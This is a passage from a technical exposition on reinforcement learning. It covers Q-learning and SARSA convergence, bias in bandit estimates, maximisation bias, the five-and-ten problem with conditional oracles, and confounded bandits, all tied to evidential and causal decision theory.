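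The learner sees one reward and one next state, not the whole distribution, so its target equals (HQ)(s,a) plus an error whose expected value is zero. The step sizes must be large enough in total for the estimate to reach the right value from any initial guess, but shrink fast enough for the errors to average out. Steps of 1/n do both, because their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite, about 1.64. With a constant step size of 0.05, the sum of squares is infinite and the estimate never stops fluctuating. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. The initial guess always keeps at least half of the weight, so if the guess was 0, the estimate for an action whose reward is always 10 approaches 5.

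Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, combined the two parts. Suppose that from some time on, no entry in the table is wrong by more than D. Each expected target is then wrong by at most γD. As the learner keeps updating an entry, its old error fades and the noise averages out, so the entry is eventually wrong by only slightly more than γD. Once this holds for every entry, the same argument applies with the smaller bound, and repeating it shrinks the errors to zero. *On the convergence of stochastic iterative dynamic-programming algorithms* (1994) proved convergence in a similar way, with one theorem for a general class of methods that includes Q-learning.

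This argument doesn't require the learner to update all entries equally often. In the Newcomb bandit and the investment game, unequal update speeds changed which action looked better and kept the learners cycling. In a fixed environment, they affect how long Q-learning takes to converge but not the values it converges to, because q* doesn't depend on what the learner does.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof works differently, and it describes exactly what the estimates mean before they converge. They treat the learner's history as a stack of cards, with the latest step on top and the initial guesses at the bottom. Each step's card records the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size α. In a game played with this stack, a player who takes action a in state s goes down from the top until she finds a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with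 probability α. On heads, she collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, she discards the card and looks for the next match. If she reaches the bottom, she receives the initial guess for that state and action, and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan proved that after n steps the learner's Q(s,a) is exactly the expected return of taking a in s and then playing this card game optimally. So even a poor estimate from a short history is a correct conditional expectation, but for a game built from the learner's past, not for the world. The conditions on the step sizes make the game increasingly resemble the world. If the step sizes sum to infinity, a player who starts high in the stack almost never reaches the initial guesses. If their squares have a finite sum, each move draws on so many cards that its rewards and next states occur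 with nearly their true frequencies.

An agent can't try every state-action pair infinitely often if it eventually leaves some states for good. Nanda and Chen (2025) show in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* that, even if every reward is 1 and γ = 0, the estimates for those states stop changing after the last visit, so for some initial guesses they stay wrong forever. Q-learning can be sure to learn every value only if some policy can get from any state to any other. This condition fails for an agent that can make an irreversible mistake, such as a robot that can break itself, unless someone resets it.

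### Learners that act on their own estimates

The limits in the table above assume a fixed policy, but an ordinary learner uses its estimates to choose actions. Tsitsiklis pointed out that Watkins and Dayan implicitly assume in their proof that the step sizes for each state-action pair are set in advance, which excludes a learner that chooses actions based on what it has already learned. His own proof allows such a learner, and also replaces the assumption of bounded rewards with one of finite variance. Q-learning therefore converges to q* however the policy changes, provided that the learner never stops trying any pair.

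SARSA's target depends on the learner's next action, so the values it converges to depend on how the policy changes. Singh and colleagues proved what they believed to be the first convergence results for any on-policy method. One result is that SARSA converges to q*, and its policy to an optimal one, when the policy becomes greedy in the limit but still tries every action infinitely often. For example, on its nth visit to a state, the learner might pick a random action with probability c/n, for some c between 0 and 1, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate.

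The proof compares SARSA with Q-learning. SARSA's target falls short of Q-learning's by γ times the difference between the highest estimate in the next state and the estimate for the action taken there. The expected shortfall goes to zero as exploration does, so SARSA behaves like Q-learning with a vanishing error. In the junction example, this shortfall is 110ε for "near", so SARSA's value for "near" rises from −1 to 10 as ε falls from 0.1 to 0. In the limit, the agent's later behaviour is optimal, so q_π and q* are the same.

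Such a schedule barely satisfies the requirement of infinite exploration. With c = 0.5, the learner makes about seven exploratory choices on average in its first million visits to a state.

Many practical systems never stop exploring. For these, Singh and colleagues analysed policies that give a fixed probability to each rank, such as 0.9 to the action with the highest estimate and 0.1 to the other. Although the ranking can change as the estimates change, SARSA still converges to a single table, which holds the action values of the policy that the learner ends up following. This policy is also the best available to an agent that has to explore at that rate. In the junction example, it chooses "safe" nine times in ten. Ranking actions by their Q-learning values does not generally give the best policy of this kind. Singh and colleagues remark that convergence partly defeats the purpose of continued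 exploration, because it requires shrinking step sizes, so the learner eventually keeps exploring but can no longer learn from what it finds.

These results support Taylor's remark, taken literally. In a fixed environment, the action values of a tabular on-policy learner converge to E[U | a, π], where π is the policy the learner settles into. Bell and colleagues obtain a similar limit when rewards depend continuously on the policy, but only for learners whose policy converges.

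Even in a fixed environment, the fixed-policy value can differ from the mixture value, E[U | a], because an agent that is unsure of its policy can treat its present action as evidence about how it will act later. Suppose the agent in the junction example thinks it is equally likely to have a careful or a careless policy. Under the careful policy, it chooses "near" 90% of the time and makes the wrong move on 2% of its visits to the junction. Under the careless policy, these figures are 10% and 18%. "Near" is worth 7.8 under the careful policy and −9.8 under the careless one. Choosing "near" raises the agent's credence that it is careful to 0.9, so E[U | near] is 0.9 × 7.8 − 0.1 × 9.8 = 6.04, and EDT prefers "near" to "safe". The interventional value weights the policies equally, which gives −1, so CDT prefers "safe".

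A learner can produce the same figures. If it follows each policy for half of its episodes and keeps plain averages, its Monte Carlo estimate for "near" is about 6.04. SARSA gives the same figure once its junction estimates are accurate. Q-learning gives 10 for any mixture of the two policies, because its target doesn't depend on how often the learner makes the wrong move. Once the learner settles permanently on one policy, the Monte Carlo and SARSA estimates move towards 7.8 or −9.8, depending on the policy.

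### How fast Q-learning converges when its policy keeps changing

The classical theorems don't establish how long convergence takes. Most later work on rates assumed that the learner gathers data with one fixed policy, or that every policy it might adopt visits all states reasonably often. Nanda and Chen dropped both assumptions. Their learner picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax rule, which gives higher probability to actions with higher estimates and becomes nearly greedy as the temperature τ approaches zero. The only requirement on the environment is that some policy can get from any state to any other.

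They proved that the learner needs on the order of 1/ξ² steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the expected size of its largest error below ξ. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many steps, the same rate as for Q-learning with a fixed policy. The step size is constant, so it must be small enough for the target accuracy.

Exploration has a much larger effect on the bound. The leading term is proportional to

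(ε / number of actions)^−(4r + 2)

where r roughly measures how many moves it takes to get around the environment. Halving ε multiplies this term by 64 if r = 1 and by 1,024 if r = 2. These figures come from an upper bound, so the actual slowdown may be much milder, though in the paper's simulations the changing policy did learn more slowly than a fixed one.

Nanda and Chen call their setting Q-learning with "on-policy sampling" because the learner's current policy generates the data. The update still takes a maximum over actions, so the estimates approach q* rather than the values of the policy the learner follows. A learner can therefore use its own history and still not estimate the value of acting as it does. The paper also bounds the distance between q* and q_π for the current policy π. Even with perfect estimates, this distance could be of order ε/(1 − γ)², plus a term that grows with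 τ.

That bound on the gap between Q-learning's limit and Taylor's expression is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exploration term alone allows a gap of about 35, although no two action values in such an environment can differ by more than 20. The gap closes as exploration stops, but the less the learner explores, the longer its estimates take to become accurate.

The analysis requires a policy that changes smoothly with the estimates, which excludes the common rule of taking the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random choices. Nanda and Chen knew of no convergence rate for that rule. Existing rates for SARSA assume a policy that responds only weakly to changes in the estimates. Such a policy cannot become greedy, so these results do not guarantee convergence to q*. This matters less here than it would for someone who wants optimal behaviour,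 because the claim concerns the values of the policy the learner actually has.

The data must also all come from the same fixed environment. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 result that SARSA learners converge only to a neighbourhood of the optimum when they pool what they learn from different environments. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how much the environments differ.

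### When the estimates share parameters

A table with one entry for every state-action pair is impractical when there are millions of states. Most large systems instead use function approximation, which computes Q from a smaller set of adjustable parameters. In the linear case, each pair has a list of numerical features, and Q(s,a) is a weighted sum of them. The learner adjusts the weights, so an update for one pair also changes the estimates for others. Watkins and Dayan warned that their theorem assumes a table and that Q-learning may not converge correctly without one.

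In a small example, an agent passes through state 1 and then state 2, with only one action available in each. The reward is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, after which the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 9 and 10. The learner estimates them as w and 2w, where w is its only weight, so it cannot get both right.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 10 |
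| Monte Carlo limit (w = 5.8) | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| SARSA or Q-learning limit (w = 6.25) | 6.25 | 12.5 |

Monte Carlo learning converges to the weight with the smallest average squared error, where each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often the learner visits it. The resulting estimates are a projection of q_π, the closest approximation to it that the features allow. With some features, the projection is still a conditional expectation. For instance, if two states have identical features, their shared estimate is the average return over both, which is the expected utility given the action and that the agent is in one of those states. But in the example, the estimate for state 2 is 11.6 although every return from that state is exactly 10, so no probabilities over the possible outcomes could give an expected value of 11.6.

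SARSA and Q-learning have different limits from Monte Carlo because their targets include their own approximate estimates. They settle on values that stay the same after applying the Bellman operator and projecting the result onto the available features. SARSA and Q-learning agree in this example only because the agent never has a choice of action.

The weight w may also diverge. Suppose the learner trains only on the step from state 1 to state 2, perhaps because its data come from another policy that seldom completes the second step. Each update then adds α(0.9 × 2w − w) to w, which multiplies it by 1 + 0.8α. With α = 0.1 and an initial weight of 1, w exceeds 2,000 after 100 updates. On-policy data prevent this, because every visit to state 2 also produces an update that moves w back towards 5.

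Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give conditions under which the linear versions do converge. For Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy, their theorem requires the data to carry enough information about every greedy policy the weights could produce, and the amount needed grows with γ. In the corrected version of the theorem, if all actions have feature lists of the same overall size, this condition can hold only when γ is below about 0.71. They acknowledge that practical problems will seldom satisfy it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Q-learning may converge without it.

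Their result for SARSA is more favourable. With finitely many states and a fixed minimum of exploration, SARSA converges if the policy changes smoothly enough as the weights change. With shared parameters, however, this guarantee is lost if exploration dies out, which is how SARSA reaches the optimal values q* when it uses a table. As exploration vanishes, the policy approaches the greedy one, which can switch abruptly from one action to another after a tiny change in the weights.

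*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) summarises later results for linear methods. Q-learning with a suitably adjusted softmax policy converges to a bounded set, so its weights cannot grow without limit, but they need not settle on one value. SARSA with a policy that is greedy apart from random exploration can "chatter", switching endlessly between policies. The learner in the Newcomb bandit alternates in a similar way, but chattering doesn't require a predictor. When the policy changes, the learner visits different states, which changes the best compromise among its estimates. The policy it has just abandoned can then have the higher estimated value, so the learner switches back.

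## What a finite history gets wrong, and actions rarely taken

The convergence theorems assume that the learner tries every action infinitely often. After a finite history, the estimates can be systematically wrong even in a fixed environment, because past rewards influence which actions the learner tries again.

### Why each average comes out too low

Suppose a learner faces two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. It pulls each lever once, then pulls whichever gave the higher reward a second time, choosing at random if they tied. The table shows what happens with the left lever for each of the four equally likely results of the first two pulls.

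| First pulls (left, right) | Chance that the left lever gets the third pull | Expected average for the left lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although the lever is worth 0.5. The same holds for the right lever. A lucky first pull usually leads to another pull, which tends to bring the average back towards 0.5. After an unlucky first pull, the agent usually doesn't try that lever again, so its average stays low.

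The individual rewards are unbiased, since every pull yields 0.5 on average whatever came before it. If a thousand learners ran this experiment, they would pull the left lever about 1,500 times in total and collect a reward of about 750, so the pooled average would be 0.5. The mean of the learners' individual averages would be about 0.4375, because it gives a learner with one pull as much weight as a learner with two, and three quarters of the learners with only one pull got 0.

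Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias:

bias = −Cov(average, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls]

The covariance is positive if the learner tends to pull a lever more often in runs where the lever's average is high. Here the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625.

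*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that no lever's expected average can exceed its true mean if the rule for choosing levers has two properties. First, a higher average for a lever must never make the rule less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, when the rule does not choose a lever, that lever's rewards must not affect which of the others is chosen. Most common rules have both properties, including choosing the lever with the highest average except for occasional random choices. In one simulation, two levers had mean rewards of 1 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of 1. After 16 pulls, the bias was −0.25 for a learner that explored at a rate of 0.1 and −0.32 for one that never explored. These errors are at least as large as the difference between the levers' means, though they lower both averages.

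Longer histories remove the bias only if the learner keeps trying every lever. In the simulations, the bias was close to zero in long runs with exploration but still about −0.2 after 1,000 pulls without exploration. In a simple example, one lever always pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. Another pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and the learner pulls it for as long as its average is at least 0.5. The learner abandons this better lever after the first pull with probability 0.4, and at some point with probability 2/3. Its estimate for the lever then stays below 0.5. Averaged over all runs, the final estimate is about 0.31, while the lever's true expected payoff is 0.6.

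*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), by the same three statisticians as the covariance formula, gives conditions under which the averages converge to the true means. The only condition on the rewards is that each lever have a finite mean. The size of the bias for a history of a given length is harder to determine. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) reports that precise results for widely used algorithms were still largely missing, and supplies them for "stable" algorithms, roughly those for which the number of pulls of each lever becomes predictable in a long run.

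An analyst can also correct the estimates. Nie and colleagues tested three methods on data from a learner with an exploration rate of 0.1:

| Method | Remaining bias | Mean squared error relative to plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| Draw two rewards each time, one for choosing and one for estimating | none in theory | 123–135% |
| Weight each reward by 1 / (probability of the action) | none in theory | 244–399% |
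| Conditional maximum likelihood | 2–9% of the original | 52–94% |

The second method uses the same idea as dividing the step size by the action's probability, which gave interventional values in the Newcomb example, and it is noisy for the same reason. Conditional maximum likelihood estimates the true means by finding the values that best explain the rewards, given the choices the rule made. It performed best, but the analyst has to know the rule and add random noise to the learner's choices. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes two newer approaches, keeping the sampling rule fixed within each batch of data and controlling the bias through regularisation.

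### Why the highest estimate comes out too high

In the three-pull experiment, each lever has an expected average of 0.4375, but the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875. The same three pulls therefore make a learner, on average, too pessimistic about each lever and too optimistic about whichever one looks best. Both biases can occur because the lever that looks best differs from run to run.

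Shin and colleagues found the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for this reason. They point out that adaptive sampling usually biases a lever's average downward, while using the data to decide when to stop or which lever to report usually biases it upward. For example, if someone pulls a fair lever until it first pays 1 and then reports its average, the expected report is 0.69 rather than 0.5. They also proved that the net bias is upward for one well-known algorithm that searches for the best lever and reports its average. A company that relied on such a report would tend to earn less from the chosen lever than the report predicted.

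Q-learning updates its estimates towards a target that contains the maximum of the next state's estimates. When those estimates are noisy, their maximum tends to be too high, an error called maximisation bias. Suppose an agent can stop, which is worth 0, or go on to a second state with ten actions. Each action pays 1 with probability 0.45 and −1 with probability 0.55, so each is worth −0.1 and the agent should stop. After the learner has tried each action once, at least one has almost certainly paid 1, and the expected maximum estimate is 0.995. After 100 tries of each, it is still about 0.05, so going on still looks better than stopping. It falls below zero only after about 235 tries of each action, or 2,350 in all.

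Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The learner keeps two tables, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one. When it updates A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A but takes that action's value from B. The luck that made the action look best in A had no effect on B, so it doesn't inflate B's estimate. In the example with ten equal actions, this gives the correct value of −0.1 on average.

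If the actions differ in value, the double estimate is too low on average, because A sometimes selects an inferior action. Suppose one action pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the learner has tried each twice. The higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.70. If the learner instead uses one try of each action to select and the other to evaluate, the expected value is 0.52. The better action is worth 0.6, so the first method overestimates and the second underestimates. But 0.52 is the correct expected utility for an agent that chooses based on one try of each action, whereas no way of choosing between these actions earns 0.70 on average.

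Maximisation bias can last a very long time when estimates are computed from other estimates. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes how an overestimate passes backward into the values of earlier actions and creates a positive feedback loop. In an experiment by van Hasselt, a Q-learner playing roulette could make any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which paid nothing. Nearly all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, the learner valued every bet at more than $22 after 100,000 rounds of updates to every action. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

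The recovery is slow because of the step sizes. Every bet leads back to the same table, so an overestimate of 1 in the highest entry adds 0.95 to the next target. With steps of 1/n, each update removes only 0.05/n of a shared error, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05). Halving it takes about a million times as many updates. Both algorithms converge to q* in the limit, but for Q-learning that limit is a poor guide to the values learned from a history of any practical length.

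On-policy learning can have this problem too. SARSA uses the estimate for the action it takes next, and if it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be inflated. Monte Carlo averaging avoids the error because its targets contain only rewards that the learner received.

### Actions with little or no probability

The less often a learner takes an action, the fewer observations it can average to estimate that action's value. If it never takes the action, the estimate stays at the initial guess, which is not an expected utility.

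EDT has a corresponding difficulty, known as the five-and-ten problem. If an agent is certain it will take a five-dollar bill rather than a ten, its expected utility conditional on taking the ten is undefined. If it fills the gap with a number below 5, it takes the five, and its certainty turns out to be justified. A greedy learner can also get stuck taking the five. If both its estimates start at 0 and it happens to take the five first, the estimates become 5 and 0, and it never takes the ten. If both start at 20, it tries each bill once and takes the ten from then on.

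Even an ordinary agent can have such certainty. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description of an agent gives probability zero to every action except the one it will take. A CDT agent always has a defined answer because it evaluates each action as if it were set from outside, and it takes the ten. According to *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, CDT's weakness is that this hypothetical world breaks a physical law, and the violation might itself have consequences.

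Exploration keeps the probability above zero, but perhaps only just. Suppose a learner takes the action that looks worse with probability 1/t at step t. The expected number of such steps in the first 10,000 is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8.

About three of the exploratory steps fall within the first ten steps. Between steps 1,001 and 10,000, the learner has a one in ten chance of not exploring at all. If the action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, ten observations leave a typical error of about 0.3. Halving that error takes four times as many observations, which at this rate means more than 10¹⁶ steps. The estimate converges, but the learner will hardly improve it in any realistic lifetime. If the learner instead explores with probability 1/t² at step t, the expected total number of exploratory steps is about 1.6, and the estimate never converges.

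### When the rare action is an accident

Even when an action's probability is positive, the conditional expectation may describe the wrong circumstances, as Taylor's critic objected. In the critic's example, someone nearly certain to choose A might choose B because of something like a cosmic ray, so conditioning on B mostly means conditioning on the ray. The critic contrasted this with conditioning on the agent's source code producing B, which is presumably the case someone deliberating about B wants to know about.

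In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes this action, it must be damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so it may rate an inferior action more highly. They conclude that undefined probabilities are not the root of the difficulty, because the conditional distribution also contains correlations with possible causes of the action, and these correlations are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose it.

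Some numbers can be added to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a cosmic ray makes the agent take the ten with probability r, and the resulting damage costs 20. The agent also takes the ten deliberately with probability d. Then

E[U | ten] = 10 − 20r/(d + r)

which is greater than 5 only if d is more than three times r. An agent that never takes the ten deliberately has d = 0, so the ten is worth −10 to it. It takes the five, and its beliefs are accurate. An agent that nearly always takes the ten deliberately values it at almost 10, and its beliefs are accurate too. When the probability was exactly zero, any small doubt would have corrected the agent's estimate. Here the doubt is already present, and it supports the bad choice.

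Exploration partly solves this problem. If the agent's own random-number generator selects the ten more than three times as often as cosmic rays do, the ten has the higher value. The random-number generator doesn't damage the agent, so most of the agent's experience of taking the ten then reflects what happens when it chooses the ten. This works only while exploration is common relative to accidents, which eventually stops being true if the exploration rate shrinks towards zero. With exploration at a rate of 1/t and one accident in a million steps, a learner's first million steps contain about 14 exploratory uses of the action it disfavours and one accidental use. After 100 million steps, there have been about 19 exploratory uses and 100 accidental ones, so its average for that action mostly reflects accidents.

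For a learner, only underestimates persist. If the accidents happen to coincide with high rewards, the action soon looks best, so the learner starts taking it on purpose and ordinary observations correct the estimate. If the accidents coincide with low rewards, the learner keeps avoiding the action and the estimate stays too low, much as it does after an unlucky first pull.

Taylor first answered the critic by pointing to her construction with conditional oracles. She then agreed that the construction doesn't address the cosmic-ray objection, and that it is unclear how a human could apply EDT. The construction does specify what to do when the probability is exactly zero.

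### Conditional oracles

A conditional oracle is an idealised device that compares two conditional probabilities. In Taylor's simplified five-and-ten problem, taking the ten has utility 1 and taking the five has utility 0, so an agent "wins" by taking the ten. The agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five, and acts on the answer. To avoid dividing by zero, the oracle compares two products:

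P(win and ten) × P(five) with P(win and five) × P(ten).

Suppose the agent takes the ten with probability δ. The first product is δ(1 − δ) and the second is 0. If δ is strictly between 0 and 1, the first is larger, so the oracle must favour the ten. If δ is 0, both products are 0 and the oracle may give either answer, including the one that keeps the agent on the five.

Taylor removes this freedom with a limit. She starts with probability distributions over oracles that give every possible pattern of answers positive probability, so δ is always positive. She allows a distribution with zero probabilities only if it is a limit of these distributions or a mixture of such limits. Since the required answer is "ten" at every step of the sequence, it is also "ten" in the limit. It isn't obvious that a consistent oracle exists, because the oracle has to answer questions about programs that consult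 it. Taylor proved that one does using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria.

The post compares this to "trembling-hand" equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only equilibria that make sense as limits of play in which everyone occasionally makes a mistake. It also lists exploration in reinforcement learning among the earlier solutions to the five-and-ten problem. The main difference is that a learner must sometimes actually take the five and lose five dollars. The agent with the oracle never does, but it needs an oracle that is always right.

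A commenter suggested a simpler trick for agents that reason by proof. The agent takes the ten whenever it can prove that it won't, so a sound reasoner can never prove this. Taylor replied that her agents don't work with proofs, and that asking whether a probability is exactly zero leads to paradoxes in her setting. For example, the oracle has no correct answer for an agent that takes an action if and only if the action's probability is zero.

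### Different trembles can give different limits

If the conditional value of an untaken action is a limit, it matters whether every way of approaching the limit gives the same number. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the number is always the same, because the ten is worth ten dollars whatever causes the agent to take it, as long as that cause does no damage.

A correction in the comments on Taylor's post describes a problem with three outcomes in which it doesn't. The agent has two parts. The first either takes an outcome worth 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between outcomes worth 1/2 and 1. Suppose the first part always passes control and the second always takes 1/2. We can let both parts tremble slightly to find out what taking 1 would be worth. Let c be the fraction of the second part's trembles to 1 that coincide with the first part trembling to 0. The expected utility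 given that the second part picks 1 is then 1 − c.

If the parts tremble independently, c goes to zero as the trembles shrink, and picking 1 is worth 1. But the trembles can be correlated, because both parts consult the same oracle. If they usually coincide, c may be 0.9, and picking 1 is worth only 0.1 however small the trembles become. The second part then prefers 1/2, so the bad arrangement persists. The comment calls this an irrational threat, since the first part would take 0 only in a situation that has probability zero.

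A tabular learner would not make this mistake, because its estimates for the second choice come only from occasions when it reached that choice, after the first part had passed control. On every such occasion, picking 1 gave a reward of 1. The action value q_π(s,a) conditions on the state as well as the action, and in this example the state excludes the coincidence that caused the mistake. The state can't exclude a coincidence between separate agents, and Taylor's example of learners that discover cooperation relies on exploratory moves that always match.

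The choice of tremble also affects Newcomb's problem. In the version where the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, an agent that always takes both boxes has p = 0, and one-boxing has probability zero. Its policy might tremble, so that it takes one box with a small probability η. The predictor responds to that probability, so one-boxing is worth 10η, which goes to 0 as η does. Alternatively, the agent might have a small chance δ of being a committed one-boxer with p = 1. Given that it one-boxes, it must be that kind of agent, so one-boxing is worth 10. If both trembles are possible, the limit is 10δ/(δ + η), which depends on their relative size.

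| Tremble | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| The policy occasionally takes one box (δ = 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Both kinds, with δ = η | 5 | 5 |
| The agent may be a committed one-boxer (η = 0) | 10 | 5 |

Any value from 0 to 10 is therefore a legitimate limit for one-boxing, and some of these values favour one-boxing while others favour two-boxing. An exploring learner that has settled on two-boxing is in the first row, because the predictor examines its whole policy, including its exploration. It will correctly learn that its rare one-boxing earns almost nothing. An evidential decision theorist who isn't sure what kind of agent she is may be closer to the last row, and she can assign one-boxing a value of 10 even though she also almost never one-boxes.

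## Hidden causes of the agent's action

One-boxing can be worth 10 to an agent that is unsure what kind of agent it is, because the choice is evidence of something the predictor already knew. An argument in a comment on a 2026 post about reward-seeking AI systems by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, implies that an ordinary learner's actions provide no such evidence. The commenter reasons that, given the policy, a learner picks its actions at random, so they aren't correlated with anything already in the environment. Anything the agent can learn about the world from an action must then come from the action's effects, so conditioning on the action gives the same value as intervening on it.

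### Three premises and a short proof

The argument needs three premises:

- Recorded causes: the state that the learner records includes everything that influences its choice, apart from its policy and a random number.
- Private randomness: nothing else in the world depends on that random number or shares its source.
- Fixed policy: the policy is the same throughout the record.

Let w stand for everything outside the recorded state s that bears on the reward and is already settled when the agent acts, such as the contents of a box. Under the three premises, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | s) whatever w is. Bayes' rule then gives

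P(w | s, a, π) = P(w | s, π) × π(a | s) / π(a | s) = P(w | s, π)

so learning the action leaves the probabilities of w unchanged. The fixed-policy conditional value is therefore

E[U | s, a, π] = Σ P(w | s, a, π) E[U | s, a, w, π] = Σ P(w | s, π) E[U | s, a, w, π] = E[U | s, do(a), π]

with the sums running over w. The last step holds because, once s and w are given, what follows doesn't depend on whether the agent chose a or something outside it set a. The proof covers only actions with positive probability.

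The randomness isn't private if two copies of the agent share their random numbers. A policy that changes can itself be a hidden cause of the agent's action, as it was in the record of 1,000 Newcomb episodes. The premise about recorded causes can fail even when the other two hold.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove that in a causal graph, if the evidence includes all the direct causes of an action, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same probabilities for every outcome. They argue that this condition holds whenever an agent learns from its own experience, because an agent is "transparent to itself" and so aware of what causes its actions. This is true by construction for a simple program whose choice rule reads only the state, a table of estimates and a random number. It is less plausible for people, or for a machine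 whose acting part receives more information than its learning part.

The commenter doubts that the argument reveals a fundamental connection between reinforcement learning and CDT, because it may only reflect that actions in training are usually uncorrelated with the environment. The proof supports this doubt because, where the premises hold, an evidential decision theorist who knows the policy computes the same values as a causal one. Learning those values therefore doesn't support one theory over the other.

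### A cause missing from the record

Schulte and Poupart illustrate their result with a sports player who is either healthy or injured, and either close to the goal or far from it, and a goalkeeper who is either fit or unfit. Each alternative has probability 1/2. The player shoots exactly when she is healthy and close, and a shot scores only if she is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit.

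The player knows her own health. When she is healthy and close, her shot scores with probability 1/2, whether she decides to shoot or someone makes her. A coach who can't see her health also finds that half of her close-range shots score, since she takes them only when healthy. But if he orders her to shoot whenever she is close, she scores only 1/4 of the time, because she is injured half the time and never scores when injured.

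Even for the player, the equality holds for forecasts but not for hindsight. If she was healthy and close but missed, the goalkeeper must have been fit, so a second shot in the same circumstances would have had no chance of scoring. Schulte and Poupart show that hindsight questions like this require a causal model even when an agent learns from its own experience.

The coach's mistake can also occur within a single agent. Suppose the player remembers only whether she was close to the goal, while her decision to shoot still depends on how her knee feels. Her average for shooting from close range is then 1/2, although she would score only 1/4 of the time if she always shot from there. If passing from there leads to a goal 1/3 of the time, shooting has the higher average in her experience even though passing has the higher interventional value.

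Like other overestimates, this one corrects itself if the learner begins to act on it. Suppose the player has scored 50 goals from 100 instinctive shots and now shoots every time she is close. Her new shots score 1/4 of the time, so after 200 more she has 100 goals from 300 shots, an average of 1/3. Soon afterwards, passing looks better. If she still takes an occasional shot at random, the average keeps falling towards 1/4. The overestimate lasts only as long as her knee continues to influence when she shoots.

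### The casino that pays against instinct

Taking control removes the bias, but it can discard useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. A confounder is a common cause of an action and its outcome. Here the confounders are whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, each true with probability 1/2. Together they determine which machine the gambler is drawn to. Gamblers don't know this, but the casino does and sets the chances of winning accordingly.

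| Gambler and lights | Drawn to | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their instincts win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors pay random gamblers to play randomly assigned machines. They measure exactly 30% on both machines, and the casino passes.

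A regular visitor who is sometimes drunk and sometimes sober would find the same 15% in her own record if she always followed her instincts. Her averages are half the interventional values, even though all her data come from one unchanging policy, because her record omits two causes of her choice. If a standard bandit algorithm chooses for her instead, its averages converge to the correct interventional value, which is 30% for both machines. The algorithm then has no basis for preferring either machine, and in simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues the standard algorithms did no better than random guessing.

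Their remedy is for the agent to pause just before acting and treat its intended action as information. Among gamblers drawn to machine 1, those who play it win 15% of the time, while those who switch to machine 2 would win 45% of the time. The same is true with the machines swapped for gamblers drawn to machine 2. A gambler should therefore always go against her instinct. She then wins 45% of the time, and she could not do better even if she knew how drunk she was and could see the lights.

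In general, an agent that intends x should choose the action a that maximises

E[Yₐ | X = x]

where Yₐ is the reward it would get from a, and X is the action it is inclined to take. This works because the intention carries information about the hidden causes. Once the agent records its intention as part of the state, its final choice depends only on that state and its own randomness, which restores the missing premise. The agent does have to go against its inclination sometimes in order to learn the value of doing so.

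Bareinboim and colleagues compared three versions of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a plausible win rate for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the higher draw. The first version ignored the intention, and the second treated it as part of the state. The third also treated it as part of the state, but started with the win rates of gamblers who follow their instincts, which are already correct for any player who follows instinct. The table shows how many fewer wins each version averaged over 1,000 plays than a player who knew the hidden causes.

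| | Ignores intention | Uses intention | Also starts with observed win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino above | 150.5 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Second casino | 83.6 | 13.4 | 4.7 |

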